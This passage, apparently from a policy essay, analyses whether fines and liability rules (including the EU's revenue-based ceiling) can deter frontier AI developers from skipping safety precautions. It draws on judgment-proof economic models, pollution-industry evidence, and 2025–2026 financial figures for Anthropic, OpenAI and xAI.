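Stigler argues that expected penalties must rise with expected gains, so that a bigger offence never brings a bigger net profit. A regulator would find that hard to arrange here, because the value of a lead over competitors depends on what the developer believes about the future. Some developers may expect the first company with a much more capable system to dominate the market. If the hypothetical developer valued that position at $50 billion and had a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $200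 billion, four times the company's net assets. A fine that took all of those assets could cancel a gain of at most $12.5 billion. A breach-based penalty therefore avoids the problem of limited assets only when the gain from the breach is modest.

Fines can ease the pressure of a race if they apply to every competitor. A developer that expects its rivals to run the full tests doesn't fall behind by running them too. Each company could still profit by being the only one to cheat, but none would have to cheat to keep up. This depends on developers trusting the regulator to catch rivals that cheat, including those in other countries.

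### Breaches beyond the ceiling

A penalty that cannot rise further gives an offender no reason to stop at a small offence. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence "marginal deterrence".

The 3% ceiling is the same whether a developer omits one important test or abandons safety work. Suppose the hypothetical developer has skipped its tests and already faces the maximum fine of $1.2 billion. Neglecting the security of its model's weights would save it another $0.3 billion. If the Commission punished both failures with one fine, the second failure would not increase the expected fine unless it made the developer more likely to be caught.

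The usual remedy is to keep fines for lesser breaches well below the maximum. Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm when people can choose between several harmful acts than when they can only commit one or refrain. But lighter fines also lead more companies to commit the lesser breaches. And if even the maximum fine fails to deter, as in the running example at 25% detection, the regulator has no heavier fine to reserve for worse conduct.

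Instead of raising fines, a regulator could look harder for the worst breaches. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police who put more effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims than into catching those who don't. The AI Office could likewise concentrate its inspections on the most capable models, so that more dangerous breaches would be more likely to lead to a fine. An order to withdraw a model would also cost the developer money, and the percentage ceiling on fines would not limit that loss.

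### The case against very large fines

If 3% is too little, legislators could raise the cap or remove it. The main objections are that authorities make mistakes, that the risk of larger fines might lead companies to abandon useful work, and that a large fine could destroy the company.

Wrongful fines are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence because they narrow the gap between a company's chance of being fined if it breaks the rule and its chance if it obeys. Suppose that, under the 7% ceiling, the hypothetical developer has a 25% chance of a fine if it skips the precaution and a 5% chance of a wrongful fine if it takes it. Obeying then saves it an expected $0.56 billion in fines, barely more than the precaution costs. If the chance of a wrongful fine rose above about 7%, skipping the precaution would again be cheaper. Garoupa and Obidzinski find in *The Scope of Punishment* that breach-based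 penalties punish more people than penalties for harm do for the same deterrent effect, which creates more occasions for such mistakes.

Larger fines can restore the deterrence that mistakes remove, but an innocent company fined by mistake then loses more. They may also let more guilty companies escape punishment. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that when penalties are severe, juries convict less readily and offenders work harder to avoid detection. Doubling a fine would not increase deterrence if it halved the chance of the fine being imposed. Concealment is probably the more serious of these problems for an authority that relies heavily on what developers tell it, and better investigators may be more useful than a higher maximum fine.

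Vague rules can also lead a developer to do more testing than is worthwhile, because it cannot tell how much the law requires and wants to be safe. In the running example, testing too much would be much less costly than testing too little. If the developer spent $1 billion a year when $0.5 billion would have been enough, it would waste $0.5 billion, while spending nothing would leave $5 billion of expected harm in place.

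The loss could be larger if developers delayed or abandoned models that would have helped people. Polinsky and Shavell reply that a high fine for breaking a rule does not deter too much, as long as authorities apply the rule accurately, because a company can avoid the fine by obeying. The rule may even deter too little. After the hypothetical developer buys its precaution, a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe remains, with an expected cost of $5 billion. A developer that obeys pays none of this, so its prices are too low and it does more of the risky activity than it would if it bore the full cost. Polinsky and Shavell consider this a serious weakness of safety rules wherever the remaining harm is large.

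The strength of that reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is a thousand times smaller would put the remaining harm at $5 million, and would reasonably worry more about lost medicines and services than about excessive AI development. Corporate fines in general show little sign of being too harsh. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that American courts fined companies an average of 33% of the harm done, although that figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

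Ceilings on fines seem usually to exist for fear of bankrupting companies. That fear is a weak objection to the $2 billion fine required in the running example, which is 4% of the developer's net assets. It matters more for a $20 billion fine, or for a young company with large debts. In competition law, the worry is that a bankruptcy leaves the market with fewer competitors. Bageri and colleagues give three replies. First, a severe fine on one company also discourages offences in many other industries. Second, an efficient bankruptcy court can keep the business running under new owners, who may behave better. Third, sparing companies that cannot pay encourages companies to borrow more so that they will be less able to pay.

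The reply about new owners is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary industries, because whoever bought a bankrupt developer might acquire its most dangerous models. A regulator would therefore have to care who the buyer was. The point about borrowing also applies to AI developers, which can influence how much any fine could take from them by choosing how much to borrow.

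## How does a company behave when it cannot pay for the harm?

A company that cares only about money and cannot pay for a catastrophe will spend on safety as though the catastrophe would cost no more than the company owns. A $1 trillion disaster would cost the hypothetical developer only $50 billion. Economists have studied this problem formally since the 1980s, and research on polluting companies has tested some of their predictions.

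### The judgment-proof model

In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. An accident causes a fixed loss, *L*. The total cost to society is therefore *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, and the efficient level of care minimizes this sum.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But when its assets, *y*, are smaller than the harm, *L*, it can lose no more than *y*. A company that cares only about its average gains and losses therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, its spending on care plus its expected loss. An extra dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society, so it spends too little on care. A company with fewer assets takes less care, and one with very few assets takes none.

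In the running example, a $0.5 billion precaution halves the chance of catastrophe, preventing $5 billion of expected harm a year. The developer refuses to buy it because it has only $50 billion to lose, so the precaution saves it 0.5% of that, or $0.25 billion. The saving would match the cost if the developer had $100 billion at stake. Because its assets are a twentieth of the harm, the developer buys only precautions that prevent more than $20 of expected harm per dollar spent, and this one prevents $10.

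Liability would still make the developer willing to pay half the price of the precaution, so a breach-based fine would only have to provide the incentive to pay the other half. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough, instead of $2 billion if the developer expected to pay no damages.

The shortfall in care is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes an injurer pay only if it took less care than the law requires. The precaution halves the developer's expected payments under strict liability but eliminates them under negligence. If courts treated the precaution as legally required, the developer would compare its $0.5 billion cost with a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $0.5 billion. Because the two amounts are equal, the developer would skip the precaution if it owned less than $50 billion.

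| Wealth at stake | Value to the company of halving the risk | Buys the precaution under strict liability? | Buys it under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.05 billion | No | No |
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | No | Indifferent |
| $75 billion | $0.375 billion | No | Yes |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Indifferent | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |

The advantage of a negligence rule depends on accurate courts. If courts noticed the missing precaution in only four cases out of five, the developer's expected liability would fall to $0.4 billion and the developer would skip the precaution. The advantage also disappears if the developer has to pay only for catastrophes that the precaution would have prevented. Those are half of the catastrophes in the example, so the threshold goes back up to $100 billion.

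A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause may also take on projects that it should not. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The hypothetical developer would continue any project worth more to it than the $0.5 billion a year it expects to lose. But even with the precaution, the project costs society $5.5 billion a year: $0.5 billion for the precaution and $5 billion in remaining expected harm. If the project's total benefit to the company and its customers were $3 billion a year, society would be better off without it. Negligence liability has the same weakness as safety rules, since a careful company pays nothing for the remaining harm.

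The model also predicts that such a company will not choose to buy insurance. Even if an insurer offered full cover at a price equal to the expected loss, the company would pay $10 billion a year, about 95% of it for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

### Likelihood and severity

Shavell's model deals with precautions that make an accident less likely. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) also considers precautions that make an accident less severe. A ship's navigation equipment helps prevent a wreck, while its lifeboats save people after one. A driver who slows down makes a crash both less likely and less severe.

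When a precaution reduces only the severity of an accident, the company has reason either to take the right amount of care or to take none. If it reduces the harm to an amount it can pay, it bears the whole loss, which gives it reason to take the right amount. Otherwise it would lose everything in an accident anyway, so it gains nothing by spending money to reduce the harm.

Suppose the hypothetical developer could build an emergency system for shutting down a dangerous model that would cut the harm from a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $200 billion. The system would save society an expected $8 billion a year, but the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it, because it would lose its $50 billion either way. If the system instead cut the harm to $20 billion, the developer would survive the disaster. Its expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion a year, so it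 would pay up to $0.3 billion a year for the system. Liability thus gives a company no reason to limit a catastrophe that would still ruin it.

A company that does too little to limit the severity of an accident might spend too much on preventing one. A shipowner without lifeboats faces larger claims after a wreck, so it may buy better navigation equipment than it otherwise would. But this happens only if the company's assets exceed the harm that would remain after sensible measures to limit it. A company with $50 billion in assets, facing $200 billion in remaining harm, would spend too little on both preventing accidents and limiting their severity.

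Many precautions against catastrophe also prevent smaller accidents, for which the company would pay in full. If the developer's extra testing also saved it $0.3 billion a year in ordinary damages claims, its total saving would be $0.55 billion and the developer would buy the testing. Under this model, companies are therefore most likely to neglect precautions that help only against catastrophes, such as security against a rare kind of attack.

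Courts could make up for unpaid catastrophes by awarding punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, in cases where the company can pay. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that even taking all of the company's assets after every accident would restore the right incentive only if those assets were at least as large as the average harm. Punitive damages can also backfire when the company controls how severe an accident is, because they increase what it pays for accidents it can afford and so weaken its reason to keep accidents that small.

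Shavell's model also assumes that spending on care leaves the company's assets unchanged. In 1990 the economist T. R. Beard pointed out that a company may pay for care with money it would lose in an accident anyway. This makes care cheaper for the company and could even lead it to take too much care. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reply that sensible shareholders would pay spare money to themselves as dividends rather than leave it exposed. The effect Beard described is tiny in the running example because the developer almost always keeps its money, and the precaution still costs it about twice what it saves.

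### Companies that arrange to own little

A company can reduce what it can lose by paying dividends. If the hypothetical developer paid $30 billion to its shareholders, who would keep the money after a disaster, it would have $20 billion at stake, and halving the chance of catastrophe would be worth $0.1 billion to it instead of $0.25 billion.

Borrowing can also lead a company to take less care. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) gives the example of an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence and will earn $200 from it. An accident would cost its victims $1,000, and effort costing the entrepreneur $18 would cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%. After an accident, the lender would take the licence and the victims would take the $200. Cutting the chance of losing $200 by 10 percentage points is worth $20, which is more than $18, so the entrepreneur makes the effort.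 But an entrepreneur who also borrows $200 against the future earnings, and spends it, has nothing left to lose in an accident and stops taking care.

Borrowing helps a company avoid paying victims only if the borrowed money leaves the company, for example as dividends or high salaries, because victims can claim any cash that stays. Che and Spier show that even a company able to pay for the harm it might cause may borrow until it can no longer pay.

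Paying victims before lenders can make the company less careful. In the taxi example, a lender who might lose the $300 would charge 11% interest, leaving the entrepreneur with only $167 to lose. The effort would then be worth $16.70, less than it costs. Che and Spier instead propose paying lenders before victims for the amount the business needs, and after victims for anything more.

Many New York taxi owners in the 1990s borrowed against licences worth about $275,000 each. Owners of large fleets split them into companies with two or three licences apiece. A jury awarded $3.2 million to one man permanently disabled by an accident, but he had to settle for $132,000. Taxi and hire-car accidents rose 41% during the decade, though Che and Spier do not show that these arrangements caused the increase.

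Oil companies reacted similarly when the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced cuts in US shipments on tankers they owned or managed. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil and bear the liability until delivery, for at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of ocean-going tankers trading in the United States that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, though some of that increase may have come before the Act.

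Greater liability does not always lead companies to split up. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks which found that oil companies responded to higher liability for spills by bringing more of their operations in-house, perhaps because they needed closer control over safety. An AI developer might keep dangerous work in-house for the same reason. Splitting up would also be harder for an AI developer than for a company that runs tankers, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and equipment. But a thinly funded subsidiary could still run the finished model.

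### Evidence from hazardous industries

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this kind of restructuring across the US economy. They studied dangers such as toxic chemicals at work, which can cause disease many years after exposure. The delay gives a large company time to hand dangerous tasks to a smaller one before workers fall ill and sue.

Their statistical analysis covers the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when companies' potential liability to workers rose sharply. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, the study measured an industry's hazardousness by how often its workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. More small firms entered the more hazardous industries. Che and Spier put the increase in small corporations at 20%.

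Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies were shedding their most dangerous tasks. A later study of the same data found more direct evidence that large companies were giving up stages of production. Van ’t Veld and colleagues offer a further explanation, that new small firms could undercut large ones because they expected to pay less of any damages. Under either explanation, dangerous work moved to companies with less to lose, but the number of new firms does not show how carefully they worked.

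*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared chemical spills in US states that imposed strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste with spills in states that did not. Under strict liability, small manufacturers appeared to cause a disproportionate number of the spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but not of halogenated solvents, a group of industrial cleaning chemicals. This evidence is fairly weak because the spill records rarely identified the company responsible, and Alberini and Austin had to infer the role of small firms from the mix of manufacturers in each state.

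*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses a change in the law as a better test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a toxic site left by an insolvent subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had previously made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it, while others already protected parents in most cases. The ruling therefore gave new protection to parent companies whose subsidiaries had plants in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere.

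Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, controlling for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Where parents gained protection, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% relative to plants in the other regions. The rise was about 17% for plants whose parents were publicly traded.

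The companies seem to have saved money on precautions. Changes to production processes that reduce pollution became 15% to 17% less common, while output and employment did not measurably change. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, so a general change in local conditions probably does not explain the increase. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances. The judgment-proof model predicts this because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

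Subsidiaries' finances then got worse. The share with a credit score indicating a high risk of late payment rose by 23%, from a base of about 4%. One possible reason is that parents left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's insolvency cost them less.

This is good evidence that companies take less care when they have less to lose, but it is less useful for predicting the size of the effect on an AI developer. Cleaning up one of the worst toxic sites costs $43 million on average, and the pollution builds up over years, whereas an AI catastrophe could be sudden and cost thousands of times more. Other environmental rules also stayed in force after the ruling, which may have kept the increase in pollution small.

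### Future profits, reputation and survival

The calculations so far include only the net assets in the developer's accounts, but owners also lose future profits if the company is ruined. Van ’t Veld and colleagues therefore use the company's market value to measure what shareholders can lose. If investors valued the hypothetical developer at $200 billion and a catastrophe would wipe out that value, halving the risk would be worth $1 billion a year to shareholders. The developer would then buy the $0.5 billion precaution even without the threat of a fine.

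This is a serious objection to using net assets alone, and it means a real developer's behaviour could depend heavily on its share price. But a company worth $200 billion would still bear at most a fifth of the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would refuse any precaution that prevented less than $5 of expected harm for each dollar spent, and it would still gain nothing from reducing the harm to $300 billion. If a high valuation rests on hopes of beating competitors, delaying a launch for more testing could also reduce the company's value.

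Trout argues that a serious AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful developer could therefore lose much of its value because of a rival's mistake, and its own safety spending would protect rivals who had not paid for it. The motive to spend on safety weakens further if shareholders expect a government rescue, because they then do not expect to lose everything.

Concern for its reputation restrains a company most when the people harmed are its customers, who can go elsewhere. Trout finds that market forces add to the pressure from liability mainly for accidents caused by products, and much less for accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers may quickly leave a developer whose model deletes their files, but they have less reason to investigate whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid.

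DuPont was a respected chemical company, but its reputation did not stop it from polluting. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents disclosed in court to study pollution that eventually cost DuPont about $1 billion. They rule out ignorance and bad governance as explanations. Given a reasonable estimate of the chance of being caught, polluting was the profitable choice, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. DuPont could afford the bill, so it was not judgment-proof. This is also a single case, chosen because things went wrong, so it cannot show how often reputation does restrain companies.

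Managers may be more cautious than shareholders because a manager has one job to lose, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) found that how companies responded to the risk of large losses was related to how many shares their managers held and how well outsiders supervised them. But pay can encourage managers to take risks. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile.

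The wish to survive can also make a company reckless when it is close to failure. Suppose the hypothetical developer has only $2 billion left, and a rushed launch has a 10% chance of gaining $30 billion and a 90% chance of losing $5 billion. On average, the launch loses $1.5 billion. But the shareholders can lose only $2 billion, so on average they gain $1.2 billion, and the creditors bear the rest of the loss. These figures exclude any harm to the public.

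The evidence is mixed on how often companies gamble like this. Akey and Appel cite several studies in which distressed companies took bigger risks and several, including Gormley and Matsa's, in which they did not. In Akey and Appel's own data, the increase in pollution came mainly from plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. They suggest that these parent companies may have cut spending on pollution control because they needed the cash, which would not necessarily mean they wanted to take more risk.

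Either motive would make a developer's care depend on how well the company is doing financially. If the hypothetical developer's market value fell from $200 billion to $60 billion, halving the chance of catastrophe would be worth $0.3 billion to its shareholders instead of $1 billion. The company would then have a financial reason to cancel a precaution it had willingly paid for, even though its models would be as dangerous as before.

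## Could the leading AI developers pay?

The richest AI developers could now pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, which not all of them could have done in 2025. Their valuations have risen, so they are less likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. But higher valuations also make a fine of 3% of revenue smaller relative to what a developer could gain by taking fewer precautions.

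### The $20 billion test

In December 2025, Trout asked which developers would go bankrupt if they suddenly faced a $20 billion liability. Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. That amount is less than a third of what Deepwater Horizon cost BP.

Trout's financial figures date from around mid-2025. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so all four passed easily. Many start-ups did not, including the French developer Mistral, which had revenue of about $30 million a year and a valuation of about $6 billion. Anthropic had revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, and Trout thought it might survive by raising more money.

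OpenAI's ability to pay was harder to judge. It had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion, but investors valued it at $300 billion. They might have paid to rescue it or rushed to sell their shares.

Trout considered Elon Musk's xAI safer than the other start-ups, partly because it controlled a very large computing cluster and partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. The second reason is weak because, under limited liability, victims could not normally make Musk pay. His fortune would help them only if he chose to rescue the company.

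The start-ups' own assets would also have been hard to turn into cash. Most of their value lay in software, brands and staff, and California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023 when the board tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman. A disaster could drive staff away as victims made their claims.

Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main distortion, and that the race for market share and other pressures matter at least as much. As one argument, Trout imagines requiring OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. Trout's gut feeling is that Altman and Musk would not act much differently.

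But the judgment-proof model also predicts little change. In the running example, putting another $20 billion at stake makes halving the risk of catastrophe worth only $0.1 billion more a year to the company, a fifth of what the precaution costs. So Trout's intuition could be right even if the judgment-proof problem is serious. Passing the test is also weak evidence about a $1 trillion catastrophe, because Trout chose the threshold to study insurance, not to predict how much harm AI might do.

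### The test at the end of 2026

Anthropic's finances have changed the most. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public in November (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In that sale, it issued about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier holdings and the sale proceeds total roughly $200 billion, ten times Trout's threshold.

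Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss arose because the company had become more valuable. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and accountants record a rise in the value of such notes as a loss. The company's ability to pay improved even as its accounts got worse, so net assets can be a misleading measure of ability to pay when a developer is growing this fast.

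OpenAI still depends on its investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue, a recent sales pace projected over twelve months, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown for two months. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. According to unverified figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A $20 billion liability would use up all of it. OpenAI could probably sell more shares to cover the liability, but only if the disaster had not frightened buyers away.

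xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, gives $86.2 billion. The higher figure may include extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Either sum is several times $20 billion, though victims could reach it only if the liability fell on SpaceX itself and not on a thinly funded subsidiary.

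A small developer with finances like Mistral's in 2025 would still fail the test. Trout expected the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and Anthropic is now clearly not judgment-proof for a $20 billion claim.

### Claims of $200 billion and $1 trillion

A company can pay more than it holds in cash if investors will buy new shares, which in principle they will do as long as the business is still worth more than the claim. If a company was worth *V* before a disaster and owes damages of *D*, it can lose up to 1 − *D*/*V* of its value and still pay. A company worth $1.5 trillion that owes $200 billion could lose up to about 87% of its value.

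The table applies this formula to several developers. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. SpaceX was worth at least $1.8 trillion when it went public, judging by Tully's ranking of the largest market debuts. Trout put Alphabet and Meta in the low trillions, and the table assumes $2 trillion.

| Developer and valuation | Largest survivable fall in value, $20 billion claim | $200 billion claim | $1 trillion claim |
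|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral in 2025, $6 billion | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |
| Anthropic in 2025, $60 billion | 67% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |
| OpenAI in 2025, $300 billion | 93% | 33% | Cannot pay |
| OpenAI in 2026, $1.25 trillion (target) | 98% | 84% | 20% |
| Anthropic in 2026, $1.5 trillion | 99% | 87% | 33% |
| SpaceX in 2026, $1.8 trillion | 99% | 89% | 44% |
| Alphabet or Meta, $2 trillion (assumed) | 99% | 90% | 50% |

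On these figures, the largest developers have far more to lose than the hypothetical developer with $50 billion of net assets. A company worth $1.5 trillion would bear the full cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe if its value held up, so it would be willing to pay $0.5 billion a year to halve the risk. This supports Trout's view that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion among the leading developers. Judgment-proofness remains a problem for disasters on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, whose $16 trillion cost is more than ten times the company's value.

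The percentages are optimistic, however, because a catastrophe would destroy much of the value needed to pay for the damage. Customers might leave, regulators might order the developer to withdraw its models, and investors might sell shares in every AI company at once.

Long contracts for computing power would make the fall steeper, because each company would still owe much of the money if its sales collapsed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year of September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion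 through 2030.

Suppliers could also compete with disaster victims in a bankruptcy, so a company with enough cash to pay a claim today may not be able to pay it after a disaster. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of its $630 billion in main computing contracts. Suppose the company went bankrupt with $200 billion in cash, owing victims $200 billion and suppliers the full $441 billion. If the court treated both groups equally, victims would receive about $62 billion, or 31 cents per dollar owed. But suppliers could rent the computers to someone else, which would shrink their claims and leave more for the victims.

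### What revenue leaves out

A revenue-based fine is meant to grow with a company's means, and for most established businesses it roughly does. Revenue is a much weaker guide to an AI developer's means, because investors value these companies for profits they expect many years from now. Anthropic is valued at about 30 times its yearly revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times, according to Trout's figures.

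Revenue has since partly caught up. At the offer price, Anthropic's value was about 19 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion, and OpenAI's target valuation is 25 times its annualised revenue. But the EU's ceiling is based on revenue from the preceding financial year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), so its target valuation is 96 times the revenue that would count for a fine in 2026. The ceiling would be about $390 million, which is as much cash as OpenAI spends in a little over three days at its 2026 rate.

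The gap between the largest possible fine and a company's value matters most when a breach would give the company a lead over competitors. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the EU could fine it at most $1.5 billion in 2027. That is 0.1% of its value at the offer price. If launching a model without proper tests raised the company's value by 1%, shareholders would gain $15 billion, ten times the largest fine. A high valuation therefore gives a developer a reason to rush, as well as a reason to fear a catastrophe.

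Revenue-based fines are most clearly unsuited to laboratories with almost no sales, because their maximum fine is a fixed €15 million. For xAI, which had annual revenue of only $100 million in late 2024, that was about 0.02% of its $80 billion valuation.

Revenue also excludes the value of models that a developer uses only internally. A developer might reserve its most capable model for speeding up its own research, which would increase sales only later, if at all. The leading companies plan something close to this. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Rijo reports that the company's share prospectus warns that its models may "imminently" meet the company's own definition of dramatically accelerating progress. Revenue from other products would still count towards the fine, but the internal model could become far more useful and dangerous without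 raising the maximum fine.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights for anyone to download. Other companies can then earn money from a model without paying its developer, so the possible harm can spread without increasing the developer's revenue. The size of a fine therefore depends on the developer's other revenue. Alibaba, a Chinese company that gives away its Qwen models, has large revenue from online shopping and cloud computing. DeepSeek, another Chinese open-weight developer, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. If the fund's trading income did not count as DeepSeek's revenue, the fine would be a percentage of DeepSeek's own sales only. The European Commission might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with little property in Europe.

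Diversified companies have the opposite problem, because revenue unrelated to AI raises the ceiling on their fines. If the Commission counted a whole group's revenue, xAI's ceiling would have risen when it joined SpaceX, even though its models were no more dangerous. If it counted only the subsidiary's revenue, a group could keep the ceiling low by having the subsidiary charge other divisions little for its models.

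### Other bases for a fine

Legislators could set the ceiling as a percentage of something other than revenue. In the running example, with a 25% chance of detection, only a fine above $6 billion would deter a developer that gained a $1 billion lead by skipping its precaution. The table shows what percentage of each alternative would allow a fine of that size. OpenAI's 2025 spending comes from Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, and the total Anthropic had raised before its share sale comes from Mowshowitz.

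| Base | Amount | Percentage that gives $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $13 billion | 46% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | $34 billion | 18% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion | 12% |
| OpenAI's target valuation | $1.25 trillion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $81 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for one year | $71 billion | 8% |
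| Funds Anthropic had raised by October 2026 | $141 billion | 4% |
| Anthropic's valuation at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | 0.4% |

Valuation comes closest to measuring what shareholders could gain or lose, and it covers laboratories without sales, but it is very unstable. CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. A cap on fines set at 3% of market value would have dropped by more than $10 billion in a few hours. Private companies are even harder to value, because their last price may come from a few investors many months earlier.

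A scandal would also lower the company's share price and therefore the maximum fine, so the worst breaches might carry the smallest penalties. Legislators could avoid this by averaging the price over the year before the breach became public. It would be harder to ensure that the company could pay. Three percent of OpenAI's target valuation would be $37.5 billion, and OpenAI already has to raise cash to cover its running costs.

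The total a developer has raised from investors doesn't fall after bad news, and an authority can usually establish it from contracts and company records. This total works well for Anthropic, which according to Mowshowitz still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised as of October. It would overstate what is left at a company that has spent most of its funding. It would also miss Google's AI work, which the parent company can fund from its own profits. If the law counted only money from selling shares, developers could borrow instead, which would leave them less able to pay for a disaster.

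A developer's spending on computing tracks its development of powerful models more closely than its sales do, and includes money spent on models it never releases. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products. Friedman intends the formula to divide the cost of a disaster among developers, but an authority could use a similar one to cap fines.

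A maximum fine tied to spending would need a careful definition of spending. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, because it rents most of its computers. Its computing costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Higher prices would also raise the maximum fine, even if a developer bought no more computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power booked at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Safety tests also use computers, so a developer that tested more would face a higher maximum fine.

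A model's cost may not remain a good guide to its danger, either. Friedman warns that a rule tied to model size could become outdated as new designs give smaller models dangerous capabilities. A rule tied to spending has the same weakness, particularly when someone can download an open-weight model and adapt it cheaply.

A high fixed minimum would require no accounting. The EU's ceiling already includes a fixed sum, and legislators could raise it from €15 million to $2 billion, roughly what the running example requires when skipping the precaution brings no lead. Every developer of a highly capable model would then face a maximum fine of at least $2 billion, whatever it sold. That would be about 1% of Anthropic's cash. It would be twice the value of Imbue, a start-up that Trout valued at about $1 billion, so the authority could never collect it in full. The threat might still deter Imbue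 from breaking a rule to save a few million dollars, but the part of the fine above the company's value would add no deterrence.

A fixed sum that high would be hard to justify for a university laboratory or a small company building ordinary models, so legislators could limit it to models with systemic risk. They could also set the maximum fine at the highest of the fixed sum, a percentage of revenue and a percentage of computing expenditure. A developer with few sales but heavy spending on computing could then face a maximum above the fixed sum.

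## What have data protection fines achieved?

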